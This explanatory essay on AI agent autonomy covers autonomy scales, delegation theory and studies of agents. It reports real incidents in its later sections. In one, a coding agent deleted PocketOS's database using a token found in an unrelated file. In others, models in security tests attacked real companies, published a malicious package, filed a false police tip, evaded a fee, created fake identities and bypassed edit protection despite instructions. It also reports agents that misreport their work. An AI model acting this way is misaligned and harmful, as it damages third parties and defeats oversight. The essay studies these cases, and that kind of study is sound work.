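Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it is allowed to do. They first rate the agent's technical capability from C1 to C5. This rating sets an upper limit on the autonomy the company may allow, from A1 to A5, and the company then chooses a level based on the risks and whether people can reverse the agent's actions. They applied the method to a data engineering agent that the company uses, and deliberately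 held it to a lower level than its abilities would have permitted. Similarly, a new accountant may know how to approve a large payment but still need a manager's signature.

Conversely, an agent with few capabilities can be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only use a calculator but runs in the background all day, processing large numbers of calculations without supervision.

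Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on tests of capability. Feng and colleagues instead propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user becomes slightly more involved in each further round, first by approving actions and then by giving advice, until the agent reaches that rate. The final round determines the agent's level of autonomy. This comes closer to measuring autonomy, but the result still depends on both the agent's design and its ability. An agent may fail alone because its developers made it wait for approval or because it isn't good enough at the task, and it would receive the same level in either case.

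Automation means that a machine does something a person would otherwise have to do. The fixed workflow that books the cheapest of three Lisbon hotels is completely automated, but it runs without intervention only because its programmer has already made the decisions. Under Barber and Martin's definition, this program would score high for booking a hotel, just as the thermostat does for keeping the temperature in its set range. Freedom from intervention is therefore informative only if we also know what the system had left to decide.

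Self-sufficiency is the ability to keep going without outside support. Suppose the password for the workshop agent's mailbox expires on Wednesday, and the agent has to wait for the organiser to renew it. The agent isn't self-sufficient, but the organiser decides nothing about the workshop by renewing the password. In Barber and Martin's terms, the organiser has changed the agent's environment. But Feng and colleagues include supplying passwords in the approver's role, so their scale partly measures self-sufficiency. That is why the workshop agent stayed at level 4 when the organiser dropped the rule about deposits.

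### The case against a single ladder

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy. The board objected that levels focus designers on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together.

That report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, to dispute a wider set of ideas. One myth is that autonomy has a single dimension, although the word covers both self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Another is that autonomy comes in clearly separated levels. They also reject the beliefs that full autonomy is always desirable and that it would remove the need for machines to collaborate with people.

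An article in War on the Rocks, an online publication about defence, likewise argues that searching for unified levels of autonomy is futile. It proposes three independent dimensions: the command relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision. The same agent might choose the sandwiches and sign a contract with a cancellation fee, with equally little supervision, but these are very different decisions to leave to it.

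Parasuraman and colleagues had already addressed part of the problem in 2000. They divided a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each function its own level. The workshop agent might have a high level for finding and comparing hotels and a lower one for paying them. A single level for the whole agent would be either an average or the level of whichever function the rater had in mind.

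Averages of autonomy levels are doubtful because, although the levels have an order, nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which rates AI systems on seven dimensions, acknowledges that its averages assume equal gaps between levels and equal weights for the dimensions, and that neither assumption has an established basis.

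There is also some doubt about whether levels help designers predict anything. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people working with automation in process control. They report that models from human-factors research were of little use in predicting performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) took a more hopeful approach and tested a range of levels in a simulated control task. Researchers had suggested that intermediate levels might keep operators involved, so that they would understand the situation when they had to step in. Jamieson and Skraaning do not rule this out, but they object that designers may learn little about a real control room from results obtained in constrained, artificial tasks.

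The main reply is that levels help organisations decide which safeguards an agent needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, a regulator might apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden the harmless ones or leave the dangerous ones with too little oversight. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a person must approve an agent's actions at level A3 unless people can reverse or mitigate them. At A4 nobody approves individual steps, so the company has to set the goals and limits carefully beforehand. An agent that changes code under version control may qualify for A3 without step-by-step approval because its changes can be undone, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant would not qualify for that reason.

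Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. If the developer added a tool that could alter a database, for example, the certificate would need renewal. Other developers could rely on the certified level, provided that the body could verify it.

However, an autonomy level is a poor safeguard by itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) assigns Feng and colleagues' levels 1 and 2 to a low risk tier, levels 3 and 4 to a medium tier, and level 5 to a high tier. The background calculator falls in the high tier if its user's only control is an off-switch, while an agent that can spend 20,000 euros after one careless click falls in the medium tier. The framework partly corrects for this by also scoring twelve dimensions of risk. Kasirzadeh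 and Gabriel similarly assess an agent's impact on its environment, the complexity of its goals and its generality separately from its autonomy. The strongest defence of autonomy scales therefore supports using several short ones, each for a stated purpose, and the critics' arguments don't rule that out.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

The ambiguity of "fully autonomous" matters most when someone proposes to prohibit fully autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that developers should stop short of the highest level of autonomy. They reviewed products and research and considered fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. For five, they found that more autonomy could bring both benefits and risks, but for safety, security and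 privacy they concluded that the risks grow. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would outweigh the foreseeable harms.

The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A system with authority to retaliate by itself might not have made that comparison.

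The five levels of Mitchell and colleagues do not grade intervention directly. They grade how much of a program's course the model determines:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in its details.
4. The model also decides whether to continue and what to do next.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

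The workshop agent is at the fourth level whether or not it has to ask about the deposit. If it wrote and ran a ten-line script to sort the hotels by price, it would reach the fifth level, called fully autonomous. The paper's text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". This matters because many coding agents routinely write and run programs, but often in a closed environment where the programs can't affect anything outside, and with a user who can stop them.

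Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy hope it would help explain human intelligence or counterbalance human error. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of an agent whose user can only observe may outweigh the benefits in most cases. But they think careful development may be justified in a simulation or another closed environment, and they note that a person can make the result worse by intervening in work too complex for them to understand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable unless developers have contained a system's effects, aligned it robustly and limited its capabilities.

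Mitchell and colleagues' argument is most convincing against agents that nobody can override in settings where mistakes are serious and permanent. It supports a ban on agents that write their own code much less well. An agent with a fixed payment tool and no one to stop it could do more damage than a coding agent in a closed environment, even though the payment agent is a level lower on their scale. The 1980 alarm fits this narrower reading, since the need for a human decision prevented a disaster.

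### Two runs without an interruption

Suppose two organisers give identical agents the same task and permissions, and both agents work from Monday to Friday without interruption. One organiser reads every step as it happens and agrees with it, but would step in if the agent chose badly. The other is away hiking without a phone. Both agents send the same emails and book the same hotel, and their records are identical.

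The two agents are equally autonomous if we count interventions, because nobody intervened in either one's work. Feng and colleagues would also put them at the same level, because the developers designed them in the same way. Zheng and colleagues' scale puts them at different levels, because A3 is informally called "eyes on" and only one of the organisers is watching the work.

Political philosophers disagree about freedom in a similar way. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master who never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. Applied to the agents, this suggests looking at who could intervene as well as who did. But both organisers have the authority to cancel the booking, and the hiker lacks only the knowledge that something has gone wrong and the chance to act on it before the agent pays.

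A tester could check for this difference by slipping a bad option into a trial run, such as a hotel room that seats only 25, and seeing whether anyone stops the agent before it pays the deposit. The records of a run that went well would not show the difference. The attentive organiser should catch the mistake, while the hiker won't find out until Sunday. But people who approve one step after another can stop paying attention, a problem that Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping". If the watching organiser also lets the small room through, that agent was in practice as independent as the one nobody was watching.

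## What a stated goal leaves the agent to decide

Both agents worked from Monday to Friday without anyone intervening, but how much that freedom mattered depends on what their instructions left them to decide.

### Open and closed delegation

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the state of the world that results from it. Anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly without knowing which one. For the workshop, g is a complete set of bookings, and α is whatever series of searches, emails and payments leads to them, which the organiser could not have listed in advance.

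In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the task completely. "Book the large meeting room at this hotel for these two days, at the listed price" comes close. In open delegation, the delegator specifies only a result, or an action so abstract that the agent has to work out what it involves. Most orders fall between the two, and the delegator and the agent may disagree about how much the agent is left to decide. An organiser who asks for "somewhere central" may mean a single district, while the agent searches half the city.

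An order can also leave the agent to decide whether to act at all. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe orders of the form "If it is the case, then do x", as when the organiser tells the agent to send the participants a reminder if they need one. The agent then decides what counts as needing a reminder, and when to check. The organiser could state the condition instead, for example by asking the agent to remind everyone who has not replied by noon on Wednesday. The agent might still have to judge whether "should be fine, will confirm" counts as a reply. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that testing a stated condition can itself be a complex action that requires discretion.

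An agent's discretion consists of the decisions that a task's specification leaves to the agent, including how to do the work as well as what result to produce. Before the workshop agent can book anything, it has to search for a plan, apply it and sometimes choose between alternatives. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these meta-actions, meaning actions concerned with other actions, and argue that delegating an open task always involves delegating some of them too. They call the freedom to choose the plan "planning autonomy" and use "executive autonomy" only for an agent that carries out a finished plan. Castelfranchi later used "executive autonomy" more broadly.

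The organiser also decides who, if anyone, checks that the work succeeded. This could be the organiser, a colleague or the agent. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, an agent becomes more autonomous in a task as its delegator specifies less, leaves more decisions to the agent, and gives up more of the checking or hands it to the agent.

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that people leave details to an agent because they don't know enough about the world, or how it will change, to specify everything, as well as to save effort. On Monday, the organiser doesn't know which rooms will still be free on Thursday or how a hotel will answer a question. The agent will learn these things only by doing the work. When an organiser divides the work among several agents, it's possible that nobody knows the whole plan.

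Even an order to book a particular room leaves the agent something to decide. If the booking site shows an error just after the agent submits the payment, the agent has to decide whether to try again and risk paying twice. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that delegating to an autonomous agent always requires leaving something open, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions as it carries them out.

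### Counting the choices

A simple calculation can show how much an order leaves open. Suppose 12 venues, 5 caterers and 6 pairs of dates would all suit the organiser, in any combination. The agent then has 12 × 5 × 6 = 360 acceptable plans to choose from. The base-2 logarithm of this number gives the size of the choice in bits. One bit is a choice between two options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so 360 plans amount to about 8.5 bits.

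| What the organiser specifies | Acceptable plans left | Bits of choice left |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 360 | 8.5 |
| The venue | 30 | 4.9 |
| The venue and the dates | 5 | 2.3 |
| The venue, the dates and the caterer | 1 | 0 |

Bits are convenient because they can be added. Choosing the venue accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 bits, the dates for 2.6 and the caterer for 2.3. By this measure, the organiser who picks the venue has made a little over two-fifths of the choice.

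The measure does not account for stakes. Choosing among five similar lunch menus counts for 2.3 bits, while deciding whether to pay a deposit of 4,000 euros counts for only one. The measure also does not account for whether a decision can be reversed. If a hotel holds a room free of charge until Thursday, the agent can change its mind before then, but it cannot get back a non-refundable deposit.

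The calculation also leaves out any option that nobody listed. The agent might find a restaurant with a private room and no need for a caterer, or ask whether the company's Lisbon office has a free meeting room. These ideas could be better than all 360 plans, or unacceptable for reasons the organiser never thought to mention. Nobody can list every option for an open-ended task, so the number of options is unknown.

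Finally, the number of options doesn't show how an agent will choose among them. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 coding agents the same ten years of trading data for a large investment fund and the same six hypotheses about the market, and left them to choose their own methods. One hypothesis concerned trading volume, which an analyst can measure in either dollars or shares. That choice explained 95 percent of the variance in the agents' estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points of growth a year, but among agents that chose the same measure it spanned no more than 0.25 points.

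No single choice mattered as much for other hypotheses. Gao and Xiao also found that the agents used a narrower range of methods than human teams had in a similar study, and that each of the two models they tested had its own stable preferences. So an agent's habits can lead to much less variety than its instructions allow. If every workshop agent preferred the first hotel in the search results, an organiser comparing several agents' plans would see them agree and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to decide.

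Other parts of an agent's instructions can influence these choices. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports experiments in political science, public health, psychology and biology in which agents given personas with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data and question. Similarly, an organiser who mentions in passing that big hotel chains are overpriced may affect the agent's choice of venue without meaning it as an instruction.

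### When the agent helps too much

An agent can also use its discretion to depart from what its principal asked for. Falcone and Castelfranchi assume that such an agent is trying to help, and classify its help by how it relates to the request:

- Literal help is exactly what the delegator asked for. The organiser requests a room at a particular hotel, and the agent books it.
- Over-help goes beyond the request without changing the delegator's plan. The agent books the room and also sends all 40 participants directions from the airport.
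- Critical help achieves the result but changes the plan. The agent learns that builders will be drilling next door to the room, so it books an equivalent room across the street.
- Hyper-critical help serves an interest that the delegator had not taken into account, and neither follows the plan nor fully achieves the result. The agent notices that auditors will be visiting the company that week and doesn't book the workshop at all.

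An agent can also combine critical help with over-help, for instance by booking the room across the street and sending everyone directions to it.

Everything beyond literal help differs from what the organiser asked for, but Falcone and Castelfranchi expect that this will usually cause no trouble. People often want initiative from an assistant. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider an agent entitled to take a step if both sides know that the delegator is committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it. Few organisers would be astonished by an email with directions.

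They describe three sources of conflict that remain even when the agent is trying to help. The first is poor coordination. If the organiser has already had programmes printed with the hotel's address, moving the workshop across the street makes them useless. Second, the agent and the organiser may disagree about what an action will achieve, for example because the organiser knows that the air conditioning in the new room fails every summer. The third concerns roles. The new room may be better in every respect, but a department head who chose the original hotel may still object to being overruled by an assistant.

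According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, an agent that can solve problems and choose between alternatives is more useful than one that just obeys, but it is also more likely to produce a result the delegator didn't expect.

An agent that misjudges what would help can do serious damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, but another, which looked out of date, contained the only copy of the access credentials for a working system. A cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about anything else. Three of the four products they tested deleted the credentials, and in one run Anthropic's Claude Code deleted all five files. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have counted that run as a success.

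In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) looked for similar behavior in three more recent models. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had another language model continue each one by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's actions. In one scenario, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow, and never requested a change. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate.

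Across all 900 continuations, however, overreach was usually slight. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten continuations received the lowest score. Scores varied more by situation than by model. Since Lim and Neo designed the situations to elicit overreach, these figures do not show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

### Tasks that succeed and still disappoint

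An agent can deliver the result its principal wanted and still break expectations about how to get there. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this an agentic delegation failure. Their definition excludes cases where the agent isn't capable enough, and it applies whether or not the task succeeded. The workshop agent would fail in this sense if it booked an excellent hotel after the organiser told it to wait for approval, but not if it searched sensibly and found nothing suitable.

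To find out what kinds of failure occur, the researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Some of the researchers first read posts and drew up categories, and a language model then helped them look for missing categories and classify the whole collection. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a comparison with human judgments on 95 posts, the model was usually right when it reported a failure but missed about a third of the failures.

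The final list has 23 categories. The table shows some that bear on discretion:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected procedure | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
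| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

Some of these failures come from how the agent uses its discretion, such as when it continues an unproductive search. Ignoring an explicit instruction is different, because the agent overrides a decision the user has already made. One user, for example, approved a plan and then watched the agent "quietly" do something else.

The percentages describe complaints, not failure rates. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or in running their own models. Mittal and colleagues used the posts to identify types of failure and a survey to estimate how common they are.

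They surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios about five of the failures. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 could describe a specific failure they had experienced. When shown the scenarios, every category was recognised from experience by at least one person. How often each category came up in the survey did not correlate with how often it came up on Reddit.

The participants also generally expected the failures they rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice. Unfamiliarity may partly explain this pattern, since people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Even so, users may rarely discover a bypassed control, whereas they can see flattery or a needless question on the screen.

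When asked what they would do differently in the long run, participants most often suggested changing the agent's instructions (36 percent of the remedies). One participant discarded all of an agent's changes, made the intended repair by hand and afterwards became "very explicit about scope boundaries". Others said they would check the work themselves or restrict the agent's permissions.

### Vagueness that suits the principal

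More explicit instructions help only if the principal wants to give them. A vague order can also let people obtain something they would be reluctant to ask for directly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task often used to measure cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 when the die showed a 1 earned an extra five cents.

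In the first study, 597 people were randomly assigned to report the rolls themselves or instruct a simple program to do so in one of three ways. The second study had 801 participants and made the use of the program optional. About half of those who had the option used it, and the results for the program cover only them. Honesty rates were very similar in both studies:

| Method of reporting | What the participant had to decide | Participants in study 1 and study 2 | Honest |
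|---|---|---|---|
| In person | What to report for each roll | 152 and 205 | 95% |
| Rules | What the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | 142 and 104 | About 75% |
| Examples | Which of three sets of past reports the program should learn from: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | 150 and 103 | About 50% |
| Goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 and 99 | About 15% |

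To cheat with rules, a participant had to tell the program to report a 1 as, say, a 6. With the dial, the participant could ask for more profit and leave the program to decide which rolls to change. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the dial makes people feel less guilty about cheating because they don't have to spell out the dishonest act.

The figure for the dial includes people who made only small adjustments. Only one of the seven settings, at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch toward profit was classed as a partial cheat. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of the participants who cheated with the dial cheated to the fullest extent. People were also less honest with rules than in person. Vagueness can't explain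 that difference, since the rules left the program nothing to decide, and the researchers had not expected it.

People usually give today's agents written instructions, so a later study is closer to the workshop. In it, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. The participants judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with the rules, but independent raters put the share at 40 percent. In this task, they did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. People may be less willing to ask for cheating when they have to put the request into words than when they can set a dial.

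Written instructions can still be vague in a way that suits the person who writes them. An organiser who writes "get the price down, I don't need to know how" can more easily benefit if the agent invents a lower offer from a rival hotel, without having told it to do so. The openness that Falcone and Castelfranchi consider unavoidable comes from ignorance, but this organiser could rule out lying in a few words. Whether the organiser would share the blame is a separate question.

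### Writing the delegation down

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, observe that decisions about what to delegate to an agent are often scattered through prompts, tool descriptions and other settings, where they are hard to review. They propose that development teams record these decisions in two documents before putting the agent to work.

The first records why the task needs an agent. It covers whether the steps are unpredictable, whether someone can check the agent's progress, whether the team can limit any harm, and how much better than a simpler system the agent would have to be. The example for a system that coordinates hospital discharges requires at least a 20 percent reduction in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. A proposed code-review agent fails the test because its work is mostly predictable, so the team would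 use a simpler AI system instead.

If the team does need an agent, the second document sets out the agent's purpose and authority, what it may remember, when it should involve others, how people will monitor it, and how to handle changes such as a new model. Authority has three tiers. The hospital system may read a patient's chart without asking, may draft discharge instructions that a clinician has to approve, and may never sign a discharge order. The document also states when the system must stop, for example if information has been missing from the chart for two hours. Without such conditions, the agent also has to decide whether to keep trying.

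A similar document for the workshop might contain the following:

| Part of the policy | Terms for the workshop agent |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Search, compare prices, request quotes and hold a room free of charge |
| May only propose | Sign a contract or pay a deposit |
| May never do | Exceed the budget, or invent a competing offer |
| Must stop and report | If it has found no suitable venue by noon on Thursday |

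Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners while developing the proposal, but have not yet tested it on real systems. An experiment by Qu and colleagues gives some idea of how much written limits can achieve. They ran Claude Code on 76 pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version stated what the agent was authorised to do. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1 percent with one model and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

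The benefit was much smaller in a broader set of tasks, where the researchers also varied the wording of the request, the contents of the folder and other details. For the model that had previously gone from 0 to 17.1 percent, the statement made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points in these tasks. Qu and colleagues also suspect that an agent with such a statement stops working out the limits of its task and only checks its actions against the text. That would be enough if the text covered every case, but a policy that prohibits deleting project files may not mention an old backup.

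Specific rules seem to work better than general ones, so gaps in the instructions are more serious. Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop language models from following instructions to cheat. A reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had a limited effect on most of the models. The most effective of the six measures they tried was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that prohibited misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may respond better to general principles. But people can only write such a prohibition if they have thought of the particular misconduct.

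A person who settles one decision still leaves others to the agent, and these may matter just as much. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts received the same data, the same hypothesis and the same definition of the quantity to estimate. They still reached sharply different conclusions because they chose different statistical methods and numbers of control variables.

Even an explicit rule does not always settle the decision it addresses. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent had to change a file that was protected against editing. When the researchers added a written instruction not to bypass such protection, two of the models stopped doing so entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, continued.

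Specifying a goal in more detail also moves work back to the principal. To leave the workshop agent no choice among the 360 plans, the organiser would have to compare the venues, caterers and dates personally, which is most of the job the agent was supposed to do. The organiser would also have to decide on Monday, with less information than the agent will have on Thursday. A seemingly prudent limit of 6,000 euros for the room would exclude a hotel that charges 8,000 euros and includes lunch for everyone.

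More detailed instructions therefore solve part of the problem and leave the rest to the person who writes the rules or the agent that interprets them. They are most worthwhile where mistakes are serious and permanent. The instruction "ask before making any payment that cannot be refunded" rules out few plans but protects most of the money. Its main drawback is that the organiser has to be reachable. The agent also has to recognise a non-refundable payment and follow the instruction, whereas a payment card with a low limit would cap the loss even if the agent did neither.

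## Limits set by the environment

People can limit an agent by restricting what it can do, as well as by giving it instructions. For example, if an agent's payment card has a low limit, the bank will decline any payment above it, whatever the agent has decided.

### What an agent can reach

An agent's action space is the set of all the actions it can take in its environment. It depends mainly on four things:

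- Tools determine which operations the agent can request, such as sending an email.
- Permissions determine what each system lets the agent do, such as read a calendar but not change it.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password.
- Network access determines which other computers the agent can contact.

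The organiser gave the workshop agent a mailbox, a calendar, a booking site and a payment card, but its action space is larger than this list suggests. It can email the finance department to ask for a bank transfer. It might also find the password for the company's travel account in an old email. Someone who connects four tools may not know everything the agent can do with them.

A smaller action space also reduces the agent's discretion, since an agent that cannot pay does not decide when to pay. However, the agent still chooses among the actions that remain.

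### Intended, stated and enforced limits

When people say that an agent has a budget of 20,000 euros, they may mean any of three limits. The intended limit is what the organiser wants the agent to stay within, including restrictions the organiser never thought to mention. The stated limit is what the organiser tells the agent. The enforced limit is what the surrounding systems prevent the agent from exceeding.

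Suppose the organiser writes "keep the total under 20,000 euros" and hands over a card that works for purchases in Portugal up to a total of 25,000 euros. The three limits then give different answers for different payments:

| Payment | Does the organiser want it? | Do the instructions allow it? | Does the card allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 euros to a suitable hotel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A deposit that brings the total to 23,000 euros | No | No | Yes |
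| 8,000 euros to a hotel that is suing the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| 900 euros to a Spanish firm for a projector | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the agent's judgement keeps it from spending a total of 23,000 euros. An agent that follows every instruction might still book a hotel that is suing the company, because nobody mentioned the lawsuit. The card also blocks payment for a projector that the organiser would have been happy to pay for.

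Lowering the card's limit to 20,000 euros would prevent the overspending on that card, but the agent could still ask the finance department for a transfer. The bank also couldn't enforce everything the organiser wants, because it can check whether a payment exceeds the limit but not whether a hotel is a sensible choice.

A rule that sets a limit is also easy to confuse with a description of a limit that the environment enforces. An agent told "do not spend more than 20,000 euros" has a rule to follow, while an agent told "the card stops at 20,000 euros" has only a claim about the card. If the claim is wrong and a larger payment goes through, the second agent has no rule against it and might conclude that someone has raised the limit.

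### The deleted database at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted online under the username lifeof_jer.

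The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers can test changes without affecting customers. According to a post on bubbles.town, it encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It then looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

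PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete customers' data. Railway asked for no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so a single request erased both in nine seconds.

Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, which left its customers without recent reservations. Railway later recovered the lost data from backups stored elsewhere. The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

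PocketOS intended the agent to work only on the staging copy and the token to be used only for managing web addresses, but no system enforced either limit. It is less certain what the agent had been told. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed safety rules it said it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself, since a model can write a convincing confession without accurately reporting why it acted.

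### Security tests that reached real companies

At PocketOS, the agent had more access than anyone realised. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the agents also had false information about their access.

All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which testers ask a model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company uses such tests before release to find out what a model can do, so it runs them without the safeguards it adds to its products.

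The testers intended the attacks to stay inside the exercise. They told the models the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The testers also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, so the models had no stated limit to follow if they could reach the internet.

| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
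| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | It downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package in a public repository | Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one to enter a security company's database. The repository removed the package within about an hour |
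| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems when it could not reach its assigned target | It stopped once it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and could not | Anthropic discovered the January incident in August, and has studied it less closely than the others |

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures. In September, it revised that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It also acknowledged that it had made stronger claims about what the models believed than their written output supported.

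### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The agents in those tests had been told to attack something, but an agent can also exceed an intended limit while doing a harmless task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less serious than the earlier incidents and reports that they had minimal real-world impact.

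In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone near the scene. The testers had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

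Police told the Associated Press that the website marked Claude's false tip as spam and that it never reached investigators (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The police called the delay unacceptable.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a researcher with a statistics project. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found a token on a state agency's public dashboard that let it search the agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic groups most of the cases under "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. It has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

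### Bad environments and bad judgement

One explanation for these cases is that people built the environments badly. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar draws familiar lessons about containment from Anthropic's July report. A token that could only manage web addresses would have protected the database. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned.

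Builders can use this explanation to see what to fix, and it is fair to the agents where the intended limit was hard to see. Security exercises often contain realistic details, so looking real is not by itself good evidence that a target is real. But the explanation does not account for what an agent chooses to do with the access it has.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave models internet access in its tests. In 9 of its 43 test runs with Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it created fake identities to press a software maintainer into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer did not accept it. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the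 behavior "to some degree", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The model took no such actions in the other 34 runs, so internet access alone does not explain the difference between runs.

The other explanation is that the agents should have respected what people evidently intended. The strongest evidence for it comes from experiments in which Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run that ended with the harmful package:

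- The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run by itself. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in about 1 percent of its steps.
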